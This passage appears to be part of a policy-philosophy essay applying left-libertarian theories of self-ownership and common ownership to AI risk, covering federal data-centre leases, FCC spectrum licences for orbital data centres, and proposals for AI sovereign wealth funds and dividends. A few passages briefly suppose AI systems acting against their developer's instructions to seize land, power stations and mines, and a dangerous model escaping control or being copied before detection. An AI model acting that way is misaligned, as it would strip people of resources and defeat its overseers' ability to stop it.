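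- **The chance of touching the person is very small.** They give no figure. One chance in a hundred of death is far above the risks that people ordinarily impose on strangers, whereas one in ten million might qualify. The condition looks at each potential victim separately, so it treats a risk to one person like the same risk to 8 billion. At one in ten million, the second would kill 800 people on average.
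- **The harm would be trivial.** Death or serious injury is not trivial, so this condition gives the developer no help.
- **Nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm.** Researchers have warned for years that AI might cause a catastrophe. A developer could say only that she had not foreseen the particular way in which it happened, and this is a weak excuse when she knew of the general danger.
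- **The benefits to others are enormous.** Their example is avoiding a social catastrophe. A model that promised higher incomes would probably not qualify, but one that might stop a deadly pandemic could.

Their paper also states that even the loose version definitely forbids acts that are foreseeably very likely to injure someone significantly when no social catastrophe is at stake. A one in a hundred chance is not very likely, but it is hardly very small. If it isn't small enough to meet the first condition, and no other condition holds, the neighbours have a complaint under the loose version, as they do under the strict one. Their wording suggests that the risky act itself violates self-ownership, although the stone from the fire in their example does hit someone. If the violation comes only with the injury, the neighbours again need a right of prior restraint, which the theory leaves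 indeterminate.

Some libertarians extend self-ownership beyond the body. According to Kolers, Roark thinks owning yourself is worth little without the air, water and food you need to stay alive. In Roark's view, someone who makes the air unbreathable attacks people's self-ownership, just as a nurse who smothers a patient attacks the patient's. Mack goes further by protecting people's powers to act on the world. One of his examples is a device that blocks all communication from a woman to people who want to hear from her. It never touches her, but he thinks it nullifies one of her powers.

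If Roark and Mack are right, a right-libertarian can object to a catastrophe that poisons the air or cuts people off from one another without believing that people share ownership of the earth. But *The self-ownership proviso* (2018), a critique of Mack and others, argues that self-ownership cannot justify this kind of limit on the use of property. Steiner and Vallentyne also think the limit Mack has found is on the use of external resources and is not part of self-ownership. Their classification seems more natural, since the people in the circle do nothing to the trapped woman's body. It also leaves more for common ownership to explain.

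### Damage that injures nobody's body

The difference between the two objections is clearest when a model harms only the natural world or only people.

| What happens | Objection as self-owners | Objection under the proviso on use |
|---|---|---|
| A pathogen kills many people and leaves land and minerals intact | Yes | No |
| Debris makes the most useful orbits around the earth unusable | No | Yes, if the developer has ruined more than her share |
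| AI systems take over most land and energy without touching anyone | Only on an extended view such as Mack's or Roark's | Yes |
| Everyone dies | Yes, for those alive at the time | No later person exists to have too small a share |

Self-ownership is the only ground for objecting to the pathogen. Each survivor would have more land than before, so a rule about fair shares of natural resources would require no compensation. Many of the worst dangers of AI are similar, because they threaten people rather than the resources people use.

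The case of orbital debris is the reverse, and resembles the earlier case of the fish in an unclaimed sea. Suppose a model that steers satellites makes an error and sets off a chain of collisions. The satellites' owners can claim compensation for their property, but people who hoped to launch something later can complain only that someone has ruined a natural resource that was partly theirs to use. Even Mack's extended view would not help them, because the accident has not nullified their powers to act on the world, which people exercised without satellites until 1957. If the orbits are worth more than the developer could pay, the would-be launchers' complaint also supports demanding security from her before she lets the model steer.

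Common ownership might add most in the takeover case. In a footnote, Steiner and Vallentyne imagine someone who appropriates the whole world except for a small plot around each other person. Nobody has touched these people, but they may not leave their plots. AI systems acting against their developer's instructions could leave people in a similar position by occupying land, power stations and mines. Vallentyne's proviso on use covers monopolising resources as well as ruining them, and since "use" includes unforeseen effects, the developer might be responsible for what her systems did. The resources would still exist, so compensation would be possible in principle. But her neighbours could collect it only if somebody could still make the systems give up the resources. If that is doubtful, they have reason to demand safeguards before she switches the systems on.

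## Conditions on public land and radio spectrum

The United States government already controls access to some of the natural resources that AI needs. It owns land suitable for large data centres and regulates all radio transmission in the country. It has set conditions on the use of both, much as joint owners might. But its control comes from law, whereas left-libertarians assert a moral claim that belongs to everyone in the world, regardless of the law.

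### Leases with conditions

On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). It directed the Secretaries of Defense and Energy each to look for at least three federal sites that private companies could lease for frontier AI data centres, defined as those able to train a model that roughly matched or surpassed the best of its time. The companies would own the buildings and machines, and the land would stay public.

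The order set out ten kinds of lease term, four of which concerned the models or the people behind them. Leaseholders had to:

- follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, which covered model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model responds) as well as buildings and equipment;
- sign a memorandum of understanding with the Commerce Department, acting through its AI Safety Institute, on joint research and evaluations of any model they developed, ran or stored at the site, in order to assess "national-security or other significant risks";
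- work with the government on recurring assessments of what the models developed there meant for national security, and give it access to them for national-security purposes on terms at least as good as market rates;
- report who was investing in the site or the models, and limit the involvement of anyone the Secretaries objected to on national-security grounds.

They also had to pay the market value of the land, cover every cost the project imposed on the government and the grid, and match their electricity use hour by hour with new clean power. The public would therefore have received payment for the land and some influence over the project.

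The evaluation term went well beyond the use of the land, since it would have covered a model trained elsewhere once a leaseholder ran it at the site. The government didn't have to show that any part of the land survived in the finished model, because the leaseholder would have agreed to the term, just as Otsuka's farmer buys land on condition that she share the harvest.

This say was limited, however. A White House release, *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), presented the terms as a way to hold developers accountable, but none of the ten let the government block a model. The memorandum was meant to "facilitate" evaluations, and the order set no standard that a model had to meet. If the institute had found that a model could help someone make a pathogen, the order would not have required the developer to stop running it.

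The government had more power before anyone signed. Applicants had to describe their planned training and security measures, and safety and security were among sixteen criteria for choosing among applicants. The Secretaries could therefore have turned down a careless developer. They could also have left terms out, because the order required each term only as far as they judged it consistent with national security or the public interest.

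### The revocation and the new sites

President Donald Trump revoked the order after 190 days, on July 23, 2025, in one sentence of Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order also offers federal land for data centres, faster environmental reviews and possible loans, grants and tax incentives. It doesn't require model evaluations, protection for model weights or work with the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Leases on military land are subject to "security and force protection considerations", which protect the base from its tenant but don't cover what the tenant's model might do elsewhere.

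The public's claim to money proved more durable than its say, at least on military land, because it rests on a statute, which a president cannot revoke. That statute, which the new order cites for military leases, requires tenants to pay at least fair market value, in cash or in kind.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Department of Energy announced its first four sites on July 24, the day after the revocation, so no developer seems to have signed a lease on Biden's terms. A signed lease would probably have stayed in force after the revocation, since it would have been a contract. But the government could have chosen not to enforce the lease's conditions, and nobody else would have had the right to enforce them. Pillsbury warned developers that political transitions might test their land arrangements too. An administration that wanted safety conditions back could put them in new leases,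 but it would have trouble adding them to leases already signed.

The four sites were Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. In July 2026 the department chose the engineering contractor Amentum as preferred bidder to negotiate a phased lease at Savannah River for a one-gigawatt data centre with its own power supply, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). At Oak Ridge the department invited private proposals but then declined them, according to Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. It had moved its attention to Kentucky and Ohio.

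The investment firm Brookfield will develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus at Paducah, on the grounds of a closed uranium-enrichment plant. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) outlines the terms. Private investors will provide more than $100 billion, and the energy company NextEra will build more generation and storage than the campus needs, so that the surplus can go to the regional grid. The announcement does not mention rent or any evaluation of models.

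Paducah is also an odd example of a natural resource. The government expects the site's cleanup, which includes treating a large plume of contaminated groundwater, to finish in 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). A left-libertarian who accepts the proviso on use would ask both what the government owes everyone else for spoiling the land and what Brookfield owes the government for using it.

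### Across the boundary in Ohio

A developer who dislikes a landlord's conditions can build elsewhere, sometimes on neighboring land. The largest federal project is at a former enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio, where SB Energy, a subsidiary of Japan's SoftBank, held a groundbreaking ceremony in March 2026. Two months later, the company applied for a state permit to build on about 1,016 acres of private land, mostly farmland next to the federal site. SB Energy told Forster (2026, *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*) that it would use both sites for a total of 10 gigawatts but had not decided how much would go on each.

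OpenAI has agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts of this campus for 20 years. In August, when Forster (2026) reported the deal in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, it was unclear whether the first buildings would be on federal land.

By then there were no safety conditions for SB Energy to avoid. But if the federal lease had required outside testing, the company could have put the machines for training models on the farmland and used the federal site for something else. Preventing that would take a law that also applied to private land, and such a law wouldn't depend on who owned the site.

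A developer may still accept the government's conditions if the land is attractive enough. Suppose a federal site is worth $50 million a year more to her than the best private alternative. She would accept safety tests that cost her $20 million a year, but if the tests delayed her models and the cost rose to $60 million, she would build on the private site. The Ohio site has some advantages, including an exemption from property tax, an industrial history and the support of the Trump administration, but its contamination will take until the next decade to clear.

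The tax advantage may not last, since the county is prepared to exempt buildings on private land too. In November 2026 officials in Pike County (2026) proposed a 15-year exemption from real property tax for each data-centre building. In return the company would pay $120 million in the first few years and then about $5.4 million a year for each building in operation. If it builds all seventeen, the payments would total $1.5 billion, an average of $100 million a year. If those buildings supply the full 10 gigawatts, and each gigawatt costs about $8.5 billion a year to run, as in Epoch AI's model, the payments amount to a little over a tenth of one percent of the campus's costs. A sum that small is unlikely to determine a developer's choice of site when one location could have power months before another.

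SB Energy needs the state permit because its plans for the farmland would affect streams and wetlands, so Ohio can restrict what happens on land it doesn't own. The company's application includes one layout that would avoid the streams and wetlands and another that would damage them most. The permit, like the county's payments, has nothing to do with which models OpenAI trains in the buildings.

### A licence to use the airwaves

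Radio spectrum is the range of frequencies that carry wireless signals. A data centre on the ground needs little of it, because its machines exchange data by cable. Phones use it to reach AI models, and drones and driverless cars need it when they rely on a model running elsewhere. A data centre in orbit depends on it more directly, since no cable can reach a satellite.

The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates spectrum between countries, describes radio frequencies and their associated orbits as "limited natural resources". Countries must use them rationally, efficiently and economically, so that all have equitable access. Radio frequencies fit the left-libertarian definition of a natural resource because nobody made them. Unlike gas, they are not used up, and a frequency can be reused as soon as a transmitter stops.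 The supply is limited because two strong signals on the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other.

In the United States, the Communications Act of 1934 lets private parties have "the use of such channels, but not the ownership thereof" for limited periods. The act requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to license this use when doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". A company can't transmit first and compensate people afterwards, so a property rule protects the spectrum.

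In 1926 an Illinois court found that a Chicago station had acquired a right to its frequency by using it first, just as a homesteader acquires a field in Rothbard's theory. American law might have continued to develop this way, as Rothbard would have liked, but Congress prevented it a year later by requiring every licence applicant to waive any claim to a particular frequency.

The FCC has regulated what stations broadcast as well as how they transmit. In 1964 a Pennsylvania radio station broadcast an attack on the journalist Fred Cook and refused him free time to reply. The FCC ordered the station to give him the time, and in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969) the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's rules. The Court reasoned that because far more people wanted to broadcast than the available frequencies allowed, the government could treat a licence holder as a trustee for those who had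 none. It held that the right of viewers and listeners, not that of broadcasters, was "paramount".

*Red Lion* is the best precedent for a public that wants to use a resource licence to set conditions on a product. Five years later, the same court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right of reply in newspapers. Newspapers also use natural resources, including land and wood, but the Court did not treat them as trustees for everyone without a printing press. The spectrum licence thus let the government impose a condition that it couldn't impose on publishers in general.

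But the right of reply was closely connected to the resource. Cook couldn't use the frequency because the station held it, and the rule gave him back a little of what he had lost. Similarly, one of Biden's lease terms required developers on federal sites to plan to offer spare computing power to start-ups and small firms without discriminating between them, which would have returned some access to people without a site. A test for whether a model can design pathogens lacks this connection because it protects potential victims, who may never have wanted the site or the frequency.

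The condition in *Red Lion* didn't last either. The FCC abandoned its general policy of requiring balanced coverage in 1987, and the right to reply to personal attacks ended in 2000.

### Coase and the auctions

In *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959), the economist Ronald Coase rejected the idea that scarcity justified this kind of control. He pointed out that land, labour and capital are scarce too, and that the price system usually allocates them. He thought the chaos on the airwaves in the 1920s had come from the absence of property rights, so nobody could sell a frequency or keep others off it. If the government defined such rights clearly, people could trade them.

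Suppose an AI company would gain 50 a year from a radio link that costs a nearby broadcaster 30 a year in interference. If the broadcaster has the right to a clear signal, the company can buy that right for between 30 and 50. If the company has the right to transmit, the broadcaster would offer at most 30 to stop it, which is less than the company would lose by stopping. The company therefore transmits in both cases, as long as bargaining costs are low, and the initial right determines only whether it has to pay the broadcaster.

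Coase showed how a frequency might reach whoever values it most, but not who should receive the money when someone first acquires it, which is the most important question for a left-libertarian. An auction can give that money to the public. In 1993 Congress authorised the FCC to auction licences, which it had previously awarded through hearings and lotteries, and the first auction took place in 1994. One auction that ended in 2021 raised about $81 billion. Most of what bidders pay is resource rent. The winners get a licence, not ownership, so the FCC can combine the public's share of that rent with technical conditions.

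Trading spectrum rights does less for people whose losses don't involve those rights. If the company used its link to run a dangerous model, the price would reflect the broadcaster's 30 but not the danger to everyone else. The people in danger could in principle pay the company to stop, but millions of them would have to bargain together. Coase accepted that the case for general regulation is stronger when a use affects many people, as with smoke.

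### A million satellites

SpaceX applied in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres. The company described the plan as a first step towards a civilisation that can harness the sun's full power (quoted in FCC, 2026). The FCC approved the constellation, called Starmind, on November 25. Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* that nine companies, five of them American, plan something similar, but only SpaceX's application has succeeded so far.

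Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, describes orbital data centres as a way around the physical and regulatory limits on ground sites. A developer who built in orbit would need no farmland, local power plant or permit from Ohio. But she would still face public control of a different kind, because she would need the FCC's permission to communicate with her satellites by radio.

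CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* sets out the main conditions. The satellites will communicate mostly by laser. SpaceX may use two radio bands only as a backup and for emergency control, and must coordinate with other satellite operators that use them. It can't claim protection from their interference, and if its own signals cause documented harmful interference, it must immediately stop those transmissions until it fixes the problem.

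That last condition is stronger than anything in Biden's leases, because it lets the public stop a harmful use of the resource. It works partly because interference is easy to define and measure, and stopping the signal ends the harm. The harm from a dangerous model is harder to define and measure, and shutting the model down may not end it, because the developer may have copied it to other machines before anyone detects a problem. The condition also leaves SpaceX free to run any model, because a satellite used to plan cyberattacks can send the same signals as one used to forecast the weather.

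SpaceX must also have one satellite working by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. If it only just met the 2038 deadline, it would have to put 500,000 satellites into service in two years, or nearly 700 a day, to meet the last one. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) reports that SpaceX now has just over 11,000 satellites in orbit. As Smith explains, the FCC sets such deadlines so that a company can't hold frequencies that others want without using them. Vallentyne's proviso on use, which forbids people to monopolise more than their fair share, could justify the same rule.

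The public may get very little money from the constellation. SpaceX obtained its frequencies by application, not at auction, and a 2000 law barred the FCC from auctioning spectrum for international satellite services. A backup right without protection from interference probably wouldn't sell for much anyway. The orbits are likely to be worth more, and the ITU's constitution puts them in the same category as frequencies, but SpaceX pays no rent for them.

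The FCC seems unlikely ever to add a condition about model safety, although "public interest" seems broad enough to include one. When astronomers objected that the satellites would spoil the night sky, the FCC replied that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. The American Astronomical Society had pointed out that no other licensing agency could consider such concerns. The safety of the models on board is further from the FCC's work than the brightness of the satellites. But its chairman, Brendan Carr, welcomed the approval, saying that America was "leading the world into the era of super intelligence". AI was therefore part of the case for the licence, although none of the conditions dealt with its safety.

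The FCC has also made it harder to raise new objections. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that reforms in July 2026 set criteria under which the agency presumes that an application serves the public interest, with closer review only in exceptional circumstances. The FCC's authority over orbital data centres could also weaken as lasers improve. Radio licensing doesn't cover light, so an operator that could do without radio even in an emergency might not need the FCC's permission.

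### The state's title and everyone's claim

The American government's ownership of its federal sites doesn't imply that it holds them on behalf of humanity. Suppose that two of the ten people in the earlier example form a state, which holds the developer's site, gas field and ore and leases them to her for the full rent of 40. If the two hold nothing else, their equal portions together come to 20. On the equal-share view, the state would have to pay the other 20 to the eight outsiders. Existing governments make no such payments. If Brookfield pays rent for Paducah, the money will go to the United States, and a farmer in Ghana will have no claim to any of it.

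The outsiders also have no part in setting the conditions. The two citizens could require safety tests or drop them, and a model that escaped control might kill all ten people. Under joint ownership, the two would have to consult the other eight, but the state's legal title lets it decide without them. Starmind's satellites will likewise pass over countries that had no vote on the FCC's decision. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 allows all states to use space and forbids any of them to appropriate it. This resembles common use, in which anyone may sit on the park bench, but the rule was easier to accept when nobody planned to launch a million satellites.

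In another respect, the state has more power than Steiner, Otsuka and Vallentyne would give the public. On their views, the public could not refuse a developer a site. But a state that had paid the outsiders their 20 would be like any other owner who has paid what she owes. It could lease the site only to developers who accepted outside testing, and none of the three philosophers would have grounds to object.

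Its authority to do so would come from owning the site, not from anyone's original claim to the earth, so a private owner could do the same. Ida Huddleston, the Kentucky farmer who turned down $33 million, could have leased her 650 acres on condition that experts approve every model the tenant trained there. The developer could have accepted her terms or, as in Ohio, approached the owner of a neighboring farm.

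## Public dividends, public shares and who the owners are

A government could take a stake in the company that uses a site instead of setting conditions on the site. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the American public to own half of each large AI company, and President Trump has discussed voluntary stakes with some of them. Other proposals would only pay people a dividend. This would give them a share of the value, but voting stock would also give its owner a say in the company, because shareholders help choose its directors.

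### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on June 18, 2026. It would create a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, and fill it through a one-time tax that companies would pay in new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the fund. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but these would make up only half of the company. If the company later issued more shares, for example to pay its staff, it would also have to give the fund enough new shares to keep its stake at half.

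The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the chips and other hardware in them, advanced robotics, or AI models that took at least 10^25 computing operations to train. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) points out that a very large number of companies could count as AI companies.

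Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from lists that congressional leaders supplied, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners would vote the fund's shares and put as many directors on each company's board as those shares allowed. In a Senate speech on June 1, also titled *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Sanders (2026) promised the government "equal representation" on each board, so that it could block decisions that hurt the public. The fund's directors could put public safety ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

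In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's Senate office based the $7 trillion estimate on current valuations. Each year 5 percent of the fund's value, or $350 billion, would be available for payments to Americans and for services such as health care and housing. If Congress paid out the full $350 billion in cash, each of 340 million Americans would get about $1,030.

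As of mid-August, the bill had no sponsor except Sanders and no recorded action since the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee on the day he introduced it (BillTrack50, 2026). Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse if it has not passed by the time that Congress ends in January 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge it under the Constitution. American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* says it is most likely an illegal taking of private property.

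With half of the votes, the fund could defeat any proposal that needed a majority, but it could not pass one on its own. That limit would matter if a company was already doing something dangerous. The fund's directors could block the training of a new model if the executives needed the board's approval, but if the executives already had the authority to train it, the directors would need at least one more vote to take that authority away.

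### Payments without votes

*The AI Dividend*, a 2023 essay on Schneier on Security by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, proposes a simpler scheme. Large companies would pay a fee, starting at a tenth of a cent, for every word their AI systems generated in the United States, with similar fees for images. The government would divide the money equally among all residents, and Schneier and Raghavan expected each to receive a couple of hundred dollars a year. At the starting rate, a payment of $200 would require 200,000 generated words per resident, or about 550 a day.

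A company that paid the fee would receive a licence to train its models on public data, whether or not the people who produced the data agreed. This is a pure liability rule, under which people get paid but cannot refuse. The fee also doesn't depend on how dangerous the data is, so a company would owe the same for a recipe as for equally long instructions for making a pathogen.

The British Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026), in *A Piece of the Machine*, proposes a National AI Dividend Fund. It would take part of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help a company create private value. One of his examples is the electricity grid, where companies such as Microsoft face waits until 2033 for a connection. His reasoning is closer to left-libertarianism than Sanders's because it ties the payment to something the public supplied. But people built the grid, so a left-libertarian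 would want to know who paid for it.

A proposal in LabourList (2026) calls for a National Data Wealth Fund, under which the British government would license its datasets, often instead of selling them, in return for royalties and sometimes equity. Because the government could refuse a licence, it could require developers to submit to outside testing before they received any data. Schneier and Raghavan's automatic licence would not allow this.

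Trump's idea is harder to classify because, according to the Congressional Research Service, no details were public as of July 2026. The companies would give up equity voluntarily, and OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want a public shareholder as insurance against regulation. If he is right, the public could receive stock but have less of a say than it has now.

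### How much of this left-libertarians could support

Sanders appeals to a principle that sounds left-libertarian: "When a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth." The resource he means is humanity's accumulated knowledge, creativity and labour, which he calls far more valuable than oil. But the bill also says that AI companies have "essentially stolen" the creative work of hundreds of millions of people. These two complaints lead to different remedies. A company that stole a novelist's book owes her compensation, and her neighbours have no claim to it. But the company stole nothing by reading the book if it already belonged to everyone, and it may owe no rent either.

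Even if data belonged to everyone, that would not justify the whole tax. A chip maker can take in $200 million a year from data centres without training a model on anyone's writing. A left-libertarian could charge for the natural value of the minerals in its chips but would have no reason to take half its stock.

The bill would take $500 billion from a company worth $1 trillion, far more than a claim to the resource rent would be worth. If the company spent as much on computing as Anthropic does, the resource rent would be about $550 million a year on the middle estimate, or $1.25 billion with carbon permits. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a permanent claim to those sums would be worth $11 billion or $25 billion, between 1 and 3 percent of the company.

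Steiner would therefore probably side with the libertarian right against this tax. Reason's *Trump Has Used Taxpayer Money To Purchase Stakes in Dozens of Companies* (2026) condemns the Trump administration's purchases of company stakes as "corporate socialism". Steiner would object to Sanders on narrower grounds, because any unpaid rent the companies owe on natural resources would be worth only a small fraction of half their stock.

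The oil funds of Alaska and Norway, which Sanders takes as models, are easier to justify on left-libertarian grounds. Nobody made the oil, and Alaska's constitution already required the state to manage public resources for the benefit of all Alaskans. According to Wielechowski's *Sponsor Statement Senate Joint Resolution 1*, the state was to save 25 percent of its petroleum and other resource revenue in a fund whose principal it may not spend. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) objects that Silicon Valley companies are very different from the industries behind such funds. For a left-libertarian, the main difference is that AI companies sell something their engineers built rather than something they found, as oil companies do.

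A more modest dividend would not require a theory about who owns data. In Quartz's *Alaska shows even people in the most conservative states*, the political philosopher Karl Widerquist complains that governments often sell or lease oil, public land and broadcast spectrum for a fraction of their true value. Governments could charge AI companies the full price of such resources and divide the money equally, though the payments would be small and carry no voting rights.

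### Americans or everyone

The bill's findings state that AI's wealth "must benefit humanity", but its payments go to people in the United States. Steiner's fund would pay everyone in the world an equal portion. The $7 trillion would come to far more per person if divided among people in the United States than among everyone in the world.

| | 340 million Americans | 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|
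| Each person's part of the fund | About $20,600 | About $850 |
| Each person's yearly payment at 5 percent | About $1,030 | About $43 |

Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population, so in a global fund they would own about $290 billion of the $7 trillion. The other $6.7 trillion would belong to people who get nothing under the bill.

If the public's claim rests on what people have written, drawn and recorded, it is hard to justify limiting that claim to one country. Several commenters on Schneier and Raghavan's essay objected that much of the data came from outside the United States, and one called the plan "cultural imperialism". Schneier and Raghavan had already suggested that other countries could charge a similar fee on AI use within their own borders. This would help a country with many paying users, but a country whose people had contributed a lot of text and could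 afford little AI would collect little.

Other countries would find Sanders's approach even harder to copy. Kenya could charge a fee on the words that OpenAI's models generate in Nairobi, but it could not take half of OpenAI. If every government taxed only the companies based in its territory, the proceeds would go mostly to the few countries where large AI companies are based, much as oil revenue goes to the countries that happen to have oil. Steiner's global fund is meant to correct for this kind of luck.

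The usual defence of paying the dividend only to Americans is that no world government exists to collect the tax. That explains why the United States would have to collect it, but not why Americans should keep all of it. Congress could pass most of the dividend on to people abroad, although a bill to do so would probably win few votes.

### Whether owners would restrain risk

People and governments that receive money from an activity have a reason to want it to continue. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial incentive to help the company grow. Byrne cites a May 2026 poll in which 65 percent of the British public expected AI's economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7 percent expected society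 to share them fairly. He hopes that a dividend would give voters a similar incentive, overcome this distrust and speed up the use of AI. But people who stop objecting to a data centre because they receive money from it might also stop objecting to a dangerous model running there.

Alaska has paid a dividend since 1982, most recently $1,702 per person in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. In a 2017 survey for the Omidyar Network, 79 percent of Alaskans called it an important source of income for people in their community, and 81 percent said it improved their quality of life. These answers don't show that the dividend makes Alaskans more supportive of drilling, and no study seems to isolate that effect. Must Read Alaska's *Alaska’s reputation soars as nation backs resource development and energy future* reports that 77 percent of Alaskans support a new gas pipeline, but they have reasons besides the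 dividend to support it. Mahdavi (2019), in *Do carbon dividends decrease political participation?*, notes that oil and gas supply between 65 and 90 percent of the state's revenue, and that by one estimate a third of its jobs depend on the industry.

Evidence from other oil regions is mixed. Kurronen's *Economics of climate attitudes in oil-rich regions* (2025) compared US counties and found less support for regulating carbon dioxide where there were oil reserves. Yet counties that currently depended heavily on mineral extraction showed more support for climate policy. If income from extraction simply made people loyal to the industry, those counties should have shown less support. But neither result concerns a dividend, and a comparison of counties cannot show why individuals hold their views.

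Mahdavi tested whether payments make people less politically active. From 1973, Alaska used oil money to pay $100 a month to long-term residents aged 65 or over. Officials didn't process applications strictly in order, so it was close to random whether an applicant received the first payment before or after the November 1976 election. Mahdavi matched the applications to the voting records of 448 people and found that those whose payments began before the election were 10 to 20 percentage points less likely to vote. This is a preliminary result from a small group of older people. He suggests that someone with money in hand might go hunting or take a holiday instead of voting, which would make the effect temporary. The later dividend to all residents, however, appears to have raised turnout in Alaska.

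Alaska may be a poor guide to an AI fund. Marks (2017) explains in *The Opportunity Costs of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* that the dividend comes from the fund's earnings and that its designers wanted to create a constituency for managing the fund well. Because the fund invests its money, it would keep earning if drilling stopped. Sanders's fund would begin with only AI stock, so a fall in the value of that stock would lower the dividend. His office maintains that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if values fell, but the fund would own half of those companies.

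Suppose a safety rule reduced the companies' value by a fifth. Each American would lose about $206 a year. If the rule also removed a one in 10,000 yearly chance of dying in an AI disaster, opposing it would mean valuing one's own life at most at about $2 million, far less than the $10 million or more that American agencies typically use. A founder with $100 billion in stock would lose $20 billion. Spreading ownership widely could therefore make the typical owner more cautious, as long as she understood the risk.

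The number of owners among the people at risk also matters. In the ten-person world, suppose the dangerous model would earn a profit of 8 and nobody pays compensation. The model has a one-in-a-hundred chance of ruining resources worth 1,500, so the expected loss is 15, or 1.5 per person if everyone suffers equally.

| Who owns the company | Profit for each owner | Expected loss for each owner | In the owners' interest? |
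|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | 8 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Two people who form a state | 4 | 1.5 | Yes |
| All ten | 0.8 | 1.5 | No |

The two citizens would approve the model for the same reason as the developer, because other people bear most of the danger. Sanders's fund would be in a similar position, since it would receive half of the profits for Americans, who would suffer about 4 percent of any harm that fell equally on everyone in the world. If the commissioners considered only their fellow citizens' financial interests, they could approve a project whose expected harm to the world was up to twelve times its profit. A global fund that received the same half would reject any project whose expected harm was more than half its profit.

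### Norway as a shareholder

The Norwegian public owns part of the AI industry through its oil fund, which is now worth about $2.3 trillion and holds shares in some 7,200 companies. The fund aims to earn good returns and to avoid companies that contribute to serious ethical violations, and in 2025 these aims conflicted. The fund sold its stake in Caterpillar after its ethics advisers objected to the use of the company's bulldozers in Gaza. According to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules* (2025), the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, feared that the same rules would force the fund to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet over their work for the Israeli government. Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) gives $230 billion as the value of the technology holdings he thought were at stake.

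In November parliament voted 85 to 17 to change the rules, and it stopped new ethical exclusions during a committee review. Chief Investment Officer's *Norway Pension Giant’s ‘Ethical’ Investment Policy Placed on Hold by Parliament* reported that the pause was due to last almost a year. Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the fund's ethics council in protest, disputed the reason for it. She told Bloomberg in *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025) that the decision "had no root in reality". Stoltenberg and Hellestveit disagreed about whether the ethical limit threatened some of Norway's most profitable shares, but on either account Norway set the limit aside for fear of losing them.

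The fund has been more assertive in its votes. In June 2026 it went against the wishes of Alphabet's management and supported a shareholder proposal for more openness about the risks of government use of the company's AI and cloud services (Nolan, 2026, *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). It also backed every shareholder proposal at the software company Palantir, including one for a human rights review. ThePrint's *$2.3 trillion Norway fund backs human rights review* (2026) connects this to pressure from the Norwegian public. At Meta the fund backed five of ten shareholder proposals, including one for an assessment of AI's effects on data privacy, according to The Next Web's *Norway’s $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann’s reappointment*.

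But the fund does not support every such proposal. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs it, voted against asking one company to report on improper use of outside data in its AI products, because it saw no significant gaps in how the company managed the risk. The fund has become less willing to press companies on environmental questions. IPE reports that it voted at 10,873 shareholder meetings in 2025 and backed 73 green proposals, down from 160 the year before. The AI proposals it supported were mostly requests for information and reviews, and none would have stopped a company from releasing a model.

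### What board seats might add

Sanders's fund would have far more power than Norway's, which usually holds only a small stake in each company. Some of the rules for Sanders's fund address the conflict Norway ran into. The commissioners could not own AI stock, and the president could not dismiss them merely for disagreeing with him. But they would be responsible for both financial solvency and public safety, and the bill doesn't rank these goals. They would also owe their appointments to politicians whose voters received the dividend.

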